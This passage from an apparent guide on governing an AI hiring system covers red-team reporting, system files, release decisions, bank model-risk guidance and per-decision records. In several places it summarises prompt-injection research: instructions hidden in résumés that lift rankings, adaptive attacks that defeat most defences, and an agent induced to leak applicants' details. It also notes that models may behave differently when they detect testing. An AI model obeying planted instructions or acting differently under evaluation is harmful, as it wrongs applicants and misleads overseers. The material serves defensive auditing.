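A well-run exercise may still examine too little. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming concentrates on models and overlooks failures that arise when models, software and people interact. Some of their examples develop only after a system goes into service. Staff may learn to ignore real alarms after frequent false ones, or a model may become less accurate as conditions begin to differ from those in its training data. Personal data may also remain in backups after the company has retired the system. Testing the vendor's model with prompts, however many, will not reveal whether the employer's recruiters have learned to dismiss warnings about suspicious résumés.

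Narrow tests are cheap, and staff can repeat them exactly. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used such a test to find out whether the instructions given to a red team affect its results. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. An AI model small enough to run on a single graphics processor then generated 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself. Because the attacker, its method and its settings stayed the same, the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording. They could not hold as much constant in an exercise where a team of people probes a company's whole hiring process.

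Majumdar and colleagues offer no experiment of this kind to show how much more a system-wide exercise would find. They acknowledge that their approach needs tools that developers have yet to build and cooperation across departments, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies. They also recommend pairing red teaming with conventional testing. This is sensible, because a narrow test suits a comparison between two models or a check after an update, but the decision to put a system into service needs evidence about the whole system.

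### When the testers find nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable even when nobody tries to measure how often attacks succeed. A failed search proves much less, because its result depends on where the testers looked and which tools they used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team at a bank. Lockpicks help testers check the building's doors, but could arouse suspicion if the testers are trying to talk their way past staff. A bank mainly worried about deception could gain false confidence from a test that shows only that its locks are good.

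The instructions given to a red team narrow its search further. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3 per cent when they asked for steps to make ricin, a poison. A team given only the ricin instructions would have reported the model as much safer than a team given the general instructions would have.

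Including examples of harmful behaviour in the instructions also appeared to raise the success rate of attacks, from 14.4 per cent without examples to 21.7 per cent with them. This result is less certain, because the examples came with particular sets of original instructions, which differed in other ways. The attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently. Even so, a reader who doesn't know what the testers had to look for can't interpret a low success rate.

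Comparing two reports calls for the same caution, because their success rates can mislead if the testers had different goals or different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Even when no attack succeeds, the 3/*n* rule doesn't make up for a poor choice of attacks.

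A defence can also do well against a fixed list of attacks and then fail against someone who changes tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had originally appeared to stop nearly every attack. Attacks designed to counter each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small model. Several defences rarely failed against standard injections, but up to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded once the attacker could watch the results and revise the wording.

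*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets and adjusted its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in the surrounding software, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The employer could use such a filter to stop the agent sending out telephone numbers. It would be less help against a manipulated ranking, because an undeserved score of 94 looks the same as a deserved one.

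Even a thorough test describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic red teaming to find out whether an update has opened a new route for attackers or weakened a safeguard that used to work. A report from before the vendor's last upgrade is mainly useful to the employer as a list of things to test again. Some recent models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so the testers should report any signs of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting on AI evaluations, includes this subject under "contamination, gaming & awareness".

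### Questions to ask of a report

Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every report at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the organisation did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system had undergone. OWASP's guide adds warning signs for buyers. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, these include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can explain or reproduce. Better providers design tests for the customer's own system, have a person check serious findings, and connect each technical failure to its effect on the business.

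Suppose the employer's board has two reports. In the two-page report from March, a security company states that the vendor's model resisted 99.6 per cent of 5,000 attacks, gives the model a safety score of 96 out of 100, and promises complete coverage of known risks.

The June report is longer and less favourable. Testers planted instructions in 1,000 résumés, and about 4 per cent wrongly rose in the ranking, after correcting for the grader's errors. The employer changed the text extraction, and none of the attacks in a second set of 1,000 worked. The testers also got the agent to reveal applicants' details to a recruiter who had no right to them, and the employer hasn't yet fixed that.

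| Question | March report | June report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers examine? | The vendor's model, with no version number | A test copy of the whole hiring system, with the version of each part |
| Who were they, and what time and access did they have? | No details | Two outside testers and a recruiter, with ten working days, first as applicants and then with the logs |
| What were they looking for? | "Known risks" | Three harms from the threat model, with success defined in advance |
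| Did they adapt their attacks? | No, they used a fixed library | Yes, they spent two days rewriting attacks that had failed |
| Can someone else check the findings? | No, the report describes none of the successful attacks | Yes, the testers saved every attempt, and the recruiter checked the serious ones |
| What did they leave out? | Nothing, according to the report | Unequal treatment of applicants, and the live system |
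| What happened afterwards? | No information | One fix has passed a retest. The other has an owner and a deadline. |

The March report is fair evidence that some version of the vendor's model resisted most of a standard list of attacks. Its score of 99.6 per cent means that 20 of the 5,000 attacks worked, and the board can't tell whether they produced a rude sentence or a stranger's medical history. A board that compared only the headline figures would prefer this report despite that gap. If the same company ran the same list on a competitor's model, the employer could use the two results to help choose between the models, but it would learn nothing from them about résumés or the agent.

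The June report gives the board enough evidence to keep the agent's search function switched off until the second fix passes a retest, and to treat hidden text as under control until the model, the extraction software or the scoring instructions change. The two days of rewriting strengthen the conclusion about hidden text because the testers could see every score, whereas a real applicant usually learns only whether they have been invited. An applicant with access to the same vendor's product could still practise on it in private.

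The board should also hear from the June testers directly. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders may recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

Neither report would help if a regulator asked whether the ranking treats applicants fairly. The June testers say they didn't examine this, and the March report's promise of complete coverage doesn't show that anyone tested it. Before answering the regulator, the board should commission the comparison of matched résumés and have someone check the selection rates of real applicants.

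## Recording the company's own decisions about the system

After reading the June report, the employer's board has to decide which parts of the repaired hiring system recruiters may use, and write down why. That record belongs in the system file, next to the evidence for the decision. A year later, a rejected applicant may ask who thought the ranking was good enough. By then, the people who decided may have left and the vendor may have changed the model.

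### What the system file holds

The file should open with the system's purpose and limits. A useful list of what to settle there comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks and issued a framework in November 2026 for examining their use of AI. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for and not for, who or what may use it, which data it may access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the system. The employer might write that the system ranks applicants for a recruiter to read and never rejects anyone.

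One person should look after the file as a whole, but each part needs an owner who will know when the facts change.

| Part | What the employer keeps | Owner | When to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The posts the system may rank applicants for, and what it may not do | Head of recruitment | Before anyone uses it for something new |
| Components | Versions of the model, text extractor and scoring instructions, and the agent's permissions | Manager of the recruitment systems | Before any of them changes |
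| Data | What the system reads and stores, for how long, and who can see it | Data protection officer | When a source or storage period changes |
| Vendor's documents | Contract, model documentation, notices of changes | Purchasing manager | With each new model or contract |
| Tests | Threat model, untested scenarios, findings, retests | Head of security | After every test or fix |
| Incidents | Complaints and failures, and the response to each | Head of recruitment | Within a week of each one |
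| Approvals | Release decisions and accepted risks | The person who approved the release | At every new decision, and on expiry |

Staff should add dated versions and keep the old ones, because past scores make no sense without them.

### From datasheets to system cards

Much of the file will come from the vendor, in document formats that AI researchers have developed since 2018. That year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those for electronic components. A datasheet covers how people collected the data, whether it concerns individuals and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended use, its limits and its performance for different groups of people.

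Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, illustrate datasheets and model cards with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for its training photographs shows fairly balanced gender labels, but about 78 per cent of the people are 45 or younger. The model card lists the risk that someone might mistake a smile for happiness. An overall accuracy figure would have revealed neither problem. For the employer, though, a datasheet covers only the training data and a model card only the model, so neither covers the résumé reader or the scoring instructions.

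In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets, an idea borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may contain several models, so it is closer to what a buyer needs. But the supplier writes it without knowing what each customer will do with the service.

Large developers now publish system cards with their main models. These can run to hundreds of pages and include red-team results, such as Anthropic's figures for attacks with and without its safeguards. In these cards, "system" means the developer's model and the protections around it. It does not include the employer's recruiters or their habit of reading only the first 30 résumés.

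An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect, and a deployer can write one itself. Because the deployer usually writes it before the system is in use, it consists largely of predictions, which someone has to check once there are results.

Work on standards has concentrated on the developer's documents. NIST published draft templates for documenting datasets and models in its *Extended Outline* (2025), and asked reviewers which parts to require and how to include test results. A full draft followed in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard. The employer therefore can't yet ask its vendor to conform to the standard.

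CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, welcomed NIST's effort but asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. Deployers have the most to gain from such guidance because they assemble the whole system.

ISO/IEC has gone further in that direction. Its standard 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including the records it keeps. Its standard 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment, and the employer could follow it almost unchanged. A vendor's 42001 certificate is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it covers how the vendor manages AI in general, not whether a particular product is suitable for ranking applicants.

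### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, wanted companies to find harm before launch instead of waiting for outsiders to find it. They proposed that employees from outside the product team audit a system during development, and that every stage of the audit produce documents. The framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
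|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's principles apply | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map, field study |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team's documents exist, and have the missing ones written | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
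| Testing | Try to make the system fail, beginning with the most serious risks | Test results, chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes with the engineers | Updated risk analysis, plan for fixes, design history file, summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for working out how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. The auditors begin the list during mapping, use it to choose their tests, and revise it once they have results.

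The system file most closely resembles the design history file, which Raji and colleagues adapted from the medical device industry, where manufacturers documented each stage of a design and the checks on it. A design history file should let a later reader reconstruct the main decisions and the reasons for them. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists. "How did you check that the extractor reads two-column résumés?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Did you check the extractor?"

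In the paper's examples, the photo booth could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with customers choosing whether to switch on the smile detector. A tool that screens reports of child abuse might not go ahead, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Both clients are invented, so the paper explains how such an audit would work but doesn't show that it prevents harm. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. It also leaves open how close to equal a system's performance must be across different groups.

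Later practice seems to have kept more of the documentation that Raji and colleagues called for than of the fieldwork. Model cards and pre-release tests are now familiar. The OCC's November framework includes documented purposes, accountable owners, approval at set points in a system's life, and independent challenge, though this resemblance does not prove that the OCC drew on Raji and colleagues. None of the framework's sixteen components is devoted to interviewing the people who built a system or consulting those it affects, although Raji and colleagues considered outside experts and marginalised groups essential to the ethical review.

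A deployer would have to adapt the mapping stage in any case, because most of the engineers work for the vendor. The employer can still interview the people who wrote the scoring instructions and the recruiters who use the scores.

### The release decision

After an audit produces a plan and a report, somebody has to decide whether people may use the system. The record of that decision should include all the options considered, so that readers can tell whether anyone weighed the alternatives. It should list open findings beside closed ones and state the residual risk in terms of people affected. Each condition attached to the decision needs to be one that another person can check.

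The record should also include any dissent and the approver's answer to it. A tester whose manager hints that the defenders should win has little protection, but being able to object in writing gives them some. The approver should be one named person with the power to refuse. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each of its AI agents, "not the committee, not the function, the human". Approvals should also have an expiry date, so that somebody has to review the decision even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

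Suppose the employer has spent early July on the questions that the June testers left unanswered. It compared matched résumés, and the copies with a career break scored 3 points lower because a scoring instruction rewarded unbroken employment. Removing the instruction reduced the difference to 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the control pairs. The text extractor now flags résumés it can't read reliably, and in a test it caught nine in ten garbled ones. The agent still shows recruiters the details of applicants for other posts.

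| Entry | The employer's record |
|---|---|
| Decision, 20 July | Release the ranking to recruiters. Withhold the emailing agent. |
| Options considered | Release both. Release only the ranking. Run the ranking for three months without showing it to recruiters. Read the first 30 résumés to arrive. |
| Findings closed | Hidden text: no successes in 1,000 new résumés. Career breaks: no meaningful difference in score after the change. |
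| Findings open | The agent discloses other applicants' details (fix due 30 September). The extractor garbles about 240 résumés a year. |
| Residual risk | About 24 applicants a year will get a score from garbled text with no warning. Up to about 0.3 per cent of hidden-text attacks like those tested could work. Selection rates for real groups of applicants are unknown. |
| Conditions | Recruiters read every flagged résumé in the original, plus 20 chosen at random from below the top 30 for each post. Recruiters send all invitations themselves. The personnel department reports selection rates by sex, age and ethnic group on 31 October. |
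| Dissent | The recruiter on the test team wanted to keep the ranking hidden until those rates were known. The approver replied that, in the meantime, order of arrival would decide who was read. |
| Approver | Ruth Calloway, director of operations, who had no part in buying the system |
| Expiry | 31 January, or on any change to the model, extractor or scoring instructions |

The agent stays switched off, even though it is simpler software than the ranking, because its mistakes reach other people at once and nobody can take back a leaked address. The ranking's mistakes reach a recruiter first. The OCC (2026) makes the same point about banks in its framework, where it says that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

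That protection does little for an applicant ranked 200th, so the record also requires reading a random sample of lower-ranked résumés. If 27 of the 270 lower-ranked applicants for a post deserve an interview, a sample of 20 has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only three do, the chance is about 21 per cent. The check will therefore expose a badly wrong ranking quickly, but it will take many posts to expose one that only occasionally misses a deserving applicant. For 40 posts a year, it means reading 800 more résumés, which takes 40 hours at three minutes each.

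Someone reviewing the decision in January could well side with the recruiter who dissented, because a hidden trial would have produced the missing selection rates without affecting anyone. With both arguments on file, the reviewer can judge the decision by what Calloway knew in July.

### How US banks did this for fifteen years

Banks use models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risks of such models, known by the Federal Reserve's letter number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve described the principle guiding it as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and bring about changes. It said that effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

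In practice, this meant that people with no stake in the result validated a model before its first use. The OCC (2011) told banks that if validators found significant deficiencies, they should not allow the model's use, or should permit it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolved them. If a lack of data made full validation impossible, the bank should document the fact, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, and models from vendors needed validation too. The documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its workings, limits and main assumptions, according to the passage of SR 11-7 in CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*

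The OCC also noted that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Recruiters will rarely complain about a ranking that saves them hours of reading, so the employer shouldn't take their silence as evidence that the ranking works.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced all this with SR 26-2, a shorter and looser text also issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The documentation section of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is two sentences long. Validation still generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier under extra controls. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the earlier figure was $1 billion. Banks will not face supervisory criticism solely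 for not following the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

Orrick, a law firm, also sees less emphasis on independence, because the quality of a validation now depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart. This change is smaller than it looks, since the OCC already wrote in 2011 that banks should judge independence "by actions and outcomes". That is also the more useful test for a company as small as the employer, which can check whether a challenge ever changed anything.

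A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose controls for it under their general risk management, and announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would request information on banks' use of AI. They cited fifteen years of supervision, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the overall revision. The OCC (2026) also wanted to reduce "unnecessary burden". Orrick adds that, according to the industry and recent OCC comments, the old guidance had come to work more like a set of rules than its writers intended, especially at small banks.

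The American Banker article partly agrees with this reasoning. It says that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had slowed careful use of them and that the regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but it objects that they put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner and an independent validator. Agents, however, work in chains where one agent's error becomes the next one's input, and SR 26-2 makes nobody responsible for the result. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must face the risks of generative AI with or without guidance.

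Supervisors continued to ask about AI. By June, examiners were raising it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

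The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap at the federal level. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and its components include testing, documentation and internal audit. The OCC wrote it for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it creates no new expectations and that banks need not assess themselves against it. A bank can now find out what an examiner may ask about an agent, which answers much of the April criticism, but it still has no standard it must meet.

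The employer isn't subject to bank examination, but it can still follow the 2011 rule on deficiencies. Calloway applied almost exactly that rule when she withheld the agent.

### Written findings in court

A company's lawyers may object to putting so much in writing. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer might have to hand over the July record, including the sentence about 24 applicants a year whose garbled scores carry no warning. It would show that the employer knew of a problem and went ahead. The American Banker article supports the lawyers' concern. It cites a report that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. It also says that vendors limit their liability by contract to twelve months' fees, and that insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

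One answer is to have lawyers commission the tests, so that legal privilege keeps the results confidential. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed for privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A witness for the employer would still have to say whether the agent had disclosed applicants' details.

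Legal privilege is also unlikely to protect routine testing. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One, a bank, to give claimants a security firm's report on the bank's data breach. A law firm had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a red-team exercise that company policy requires every year. Sending the report to the vendor can also weaken a claim to privilege, and a report that only lawyers may read cannot help the engineers who have to fix the system.

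Without a record, the employer would still face most of the damaging evidence. The testers remember what they found, the vendor has logs, and recruiters have emailed each other about it. But the employer would lose its proof that it looked for problems, repaired two of them and kept the agent switched off. Destroying documents after a complaint arrives is worse, because courts can punish a party for it.

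US law gives some protection to a company that acts on what it learns. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, though the rule doesn't usually cover the report that led to the repair. Other countries have different rules on privilege and disclosure.

For decisions about people's jobs, the case for keeping the record is much stronger than the case against it. The employer can reduce its legal risk by writing findings as facts, such as "7 of 10 attempts succeeded", and leaving out remarks like "this is a lawsuit waiting to happen". It can put legal questions to its lawyers in a separate document and reserve privileged investigations for complaints that are likely to reach court. An open finding that nobody has touched for a year is the entry most likely to hurt the employer. If the repair to the agent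 misses its September deadline, the owner should record the delay, the reason and the new date that week.

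## Recording each decision the system makes or influences

A decision record is good enough if a stranger who has only the record and the documents it cites can establish the outcome, the inputs, the software versions, the rule people applied, and who could have changed the result.

Suppose Peter Novak applied to the employer in September for a post as warehouse shift supervisor, a job he had done elsewhere for six years. He received a standard rejection, and in November he writes to ask why. The recruiter who handled the post has left and the vendor will retire the model in December, so whoever answers his letter has to work from the record.

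### Reviewing the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues designed reviewability for inquiries like this one. They divide automated decision-making into four stages and ask what people should record at each, so that others can later examine a single decision or the whole process.

| Stage | What people record | Example at the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, the reasons for having it, impact assessments, contracts and checks on suppliers | The proposal to rank applicants by machine, and the vendor's contract |
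| Model building | Where the data came from, what the developers chose to measure, the methods they tried, and the test results | The vendor's documents, and the employer's own scoring instructions |
| Decision-making | Procedures and staff training, each input and output, what users saw and did, and what followed | Novak's résumé and score, the files the recruiter opened, and the rejection email |
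| Investigation | Who checked the system, why, what they found and changed, and what the company disclosed to whom | The reply to Novak and the documents sent with it |

Records of commissioning and model building belong mostly in the system file, while records of decision-making make up the decision record. An investigation can add to either.

An explanation of the model would cover only a small part of this. It might show that Novak received a low score because the text given to the model didn't mention a forklift licence. But his résumé did list the licence, and the extraction software had scrambled the page before the model processed it. The model worked correctly, so explaining it would not reveal the fault.

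Cobbe and colleagues based their approach on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. The courts generally examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was the right one. For example, they ask whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, or left the decision entirely to someone else. A reviewer can check the same things in the hiring system by looking at its instructions, the text the model received and what the recruiter did with the score, without knowing how the model works inside. Cobbe and colleagues do not propose that private companies meet the legal standards for public bodies.

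The records have to cover what people and software did, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. The employer's rules require recruiters to read 20 résumés chosen at random from below the top 30. The records for September should include a list of the files the recruiter opened, because a copy of the rule is no evidence that the recruiter followed it.

### Tracing data from one system to the next

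Novak's résumé passed through an upload form, the extraction software, the vendor's model and the ranking before a recruiter saw anything. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out that people usually lose sight of data when it crosses from one program or company to another. They propose decision provenance, which means recording where data came from, how each system processed it and where it went next, much as manufacturers trace parts through a supply chain.

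An investigator can use the trail to trace Novak's score back to the scrambled text and the version of the extractor that produced it, then list every other applicant whose résumé that version read. Singh and colleagues add that a company can act on the trail while a system is running, for instance by refusing data from an unreliable source. They set out a concept and leave much of the work of doing this on a large scale to later research.

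### Three proposals for the contents of a record

Cobbe and colleagues also left the format of the records to others. Three papers from 2026 propose what a record of one decision should contain.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) addresses the problem of evidence scattered across tools, where one tool logs the model's prediction, another logs the rules, and a third logs the health of the computers. Its Decision Event Schema joins these records in a single format that a program can check. The schema has six groups of fields, each meant to guard against one way that records lose their value, such as when descriptions no longer match the live rules.

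| Group | What it holds | For Novak's application |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | What started the decision, each input with its source and version, and the configuration | Résumé, job description, extractor version |
| Decision logic | The rules or model used, the output, and any alternatives | Model version, score of 58, 203rd of 300 |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that supplied or received a result, and what happens if one fails | The extractor supplies the model, and the ranking goes to the recruiter's screen |
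| Quality indicators | Confidence, missing or old data, level of risk, alerts | No warning from the extractor |
| Human override | Whether a person changed the result, who, why and how quickly | No change |
| Temporal metadata | Time, place in the sequence, protection against tampering, retention period | Scored on 3 September at 19:15 |

Only ten fields are required: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, the sequence number, a safeguard against tampering, and the level of detail. A record with only these fields would pass the format's checks but fail the stranger's test, because it need not include the résumé or the model's version.

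Solozobov allows such short records because the fastest systems can't store everything about every decision, but recommends more detail for high-risk ones. The employer has no reason to shorten its records, since a full one takes up an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes and 12,000 a year would need at most 240 megabytes, plus space for the résumés.

The override field works less well for a ranking. A "no" could mean that a recruiter read Novak's résumé and agreed with the score, or that nobody opened it. The employer therefore needs a separate field to record what the recruiter read.

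*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) pays more attention to the options a system rejected. It presents a design for software that receives a request and chooses, from the available tools, one that company policy allows. The software keeps a "decision artifact", which lists the options, the reasons for rejecting some of them and the reason for the final choice. Chernov compared this record with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a computer system one at a time. For the comparison, Chernov wrote six questions as examples of what an auditor might ask, then checked which ones could be answered from each record alone.

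| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative that it rejected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

The result of six against two follows largely from the choice of questions. An admission controller receives only one proposal, so its log can't contain a choice between several, as Chernov acknowledges. The artifact also got full marks on the questions even though it was incomplete. By Chernov's definition an artifact has seven parts. The prototype recorded three of them fully and three partly, and it didn't record the seventh, the circumstances at the time of the decision.

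For the last question, Chernov checked ten decisions about software settings by picking the highest-ranked option in each artifact that had passed the policy. All ten matched the system's choices. This confirms that the choices followed from the recorded rankings, but not that the rankings were right. The same check on Novak's application would confirm that a score of 58 belonged in 203rd place, but would not reveal the scrambled résumé.

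Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, begins with the reader. A record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it (or learn why nobody can) and challenge it. To find out what that requires, Brandes asked what a reader could no longer do if one answer were missing, and arrived at ten questions:

1. What did someone assert, and who was it?
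2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

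Brandes tried the questions on three invented cases: a disputed label in a dataset, a photograph for an advertising campaign, and a change to the registered plan of a clinical trial. Each involved a status that people tend to read too broadly. The photograph's "release", for example, covered one web page in three countries for six months, with paid social media explicitly excluded in the record.

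Brandes then altered two of the records to find the limits of automatic checking. The altered label record hid a disagreement among the people labelling the data. It passed all four of Brandes's automatic checks, and only a comparison with a log kept by someone else would expose the omission. The altered trial record was truthful, but the decision in it was wrong. The rule covered only changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, and this change came earlier. The automatic checks missed the error too, but a person who applied the stated rule to the listed dates would find it, so Brandes counts this record as sufficient.

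Checking that a record has all its parts achieves even less. Brandes made 164 copies of the three records and put one fault in each copy. Basic validation rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including those with an answer left blank. The totals depend on which faults Brandes chose to plant, but the employer should still take seriously that records with blank answers passed.

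Real records have similar gaps. Online platforms in the European Union must give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and they send a version to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. A stricter reading would raise the count from 18 to 24.

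Independent researchers wrote all three papers, and none of the papers tests its format in a working company. The formats have different gaps, so the employer can combine them. Solozobov covers versions, timing and overrides but has no field for how someone can challenge a decision. Chernov adds the rejected alternatives, which are the other applicants in a ranking. Brandes adds limits and challenges, but the underlying format has no category for a model's output.

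### A record for one rejected applicant

A combined record for Novak could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Post W-112, applicant A-5127. Not invited to interview. |
| Original résumé | Two pages in two columns, as uploaded |
| Text the model received | The full extracted text, with no warning from the extractor |
| Versions and settings | The model version that the vendor returned with the score, extractor 3.2, scoring instructions of 10 July, job description 4, randomness at the vendor's default |
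| Output | Score 58, 203rd of 300. Reason written by the model: "Limited experience of leading a team." |
| Comparison list | Scores and ranks of all 300 applicants, by number |
| Rule | Recruiters read the top 30, every flagged résumé and 20 chosen at random from the rest (release decision of 20 July) |
| What the recruiter did | Recruiter R-07 opened 54 résumés: the top 30, 4 flagged and 20 at random. A-5127 was not among them. |
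| Who could change the result | R-07 until the post closed, and the head of recruitment afterwards |
| Times (UTC) | Received 3 September, 19:14. Scored 19:15. Post closed 18 September, 14:00. Email sent 14:06. |
| Limits | The score compares a résumé with a job description. It does not measure the person's ability or apply to other posts. |
| Challenge | The applicant writes to the head of recruitment, and a recruiter who did not handle the post reads the original résumé |

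The employee who opens Novak's letter can compare the résumé with the extracted text and see within minutes that the software mixed up the columns and lost the licence. Novak is one of about 24 applicants a year whose garbled résumés carry no warning, a risk the employer accepted in July. The record also shows that no recruiter read his application, though one could have.

Removing any one of these fields leaves a question that nobody can answer.

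| Missing field | What nobody can establish |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Which decision the rest of the record belongs to |
| Original résumé | Whether the software lost anything. The licence would seem never to have been there. |
| Text the model received | What the model read. A newer extractor might read the same page correctly. |
| Versions and settings | Whether a change to the software altered the score |
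| Output | Whether Novak missed the top 30 narrowly or by a long way |
| Comparison list | Whether a score of 58 belonged in 203rd place |
| Rule | Whether the recruiter should have read his résumé |
| What the recruiter did | Whether anyone considered him |
| Who could change the result | Who could have corrected the mistake, and until when |
| Times | Which instructions were in force, and whether the score arrived before the post closed |
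| Limits | Whether another department may reuse the score |
| Challenge | Where Novak should send his objection |

Even the full record can't show whether Novak would have been a better supervisor than the person the employer hired. It can't prove that the employer chose well in general, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists hiring among the decisions whose alternative outcome nobody can observe.

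### Scores that vary and models that disappear

Staff can check this by running the score again. Because scores vary between runs, the record must include the original output, and staff should treat any reruns as a sample. Suppose they score Novak's garbled text 20 times and get results between 54 and 62, then score a correct copy 20 times and get results between 78 and 85. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain his 58. If both sets had ranged from 50 to 85, staff would have learned mainly that the score was unreliable for everyone.

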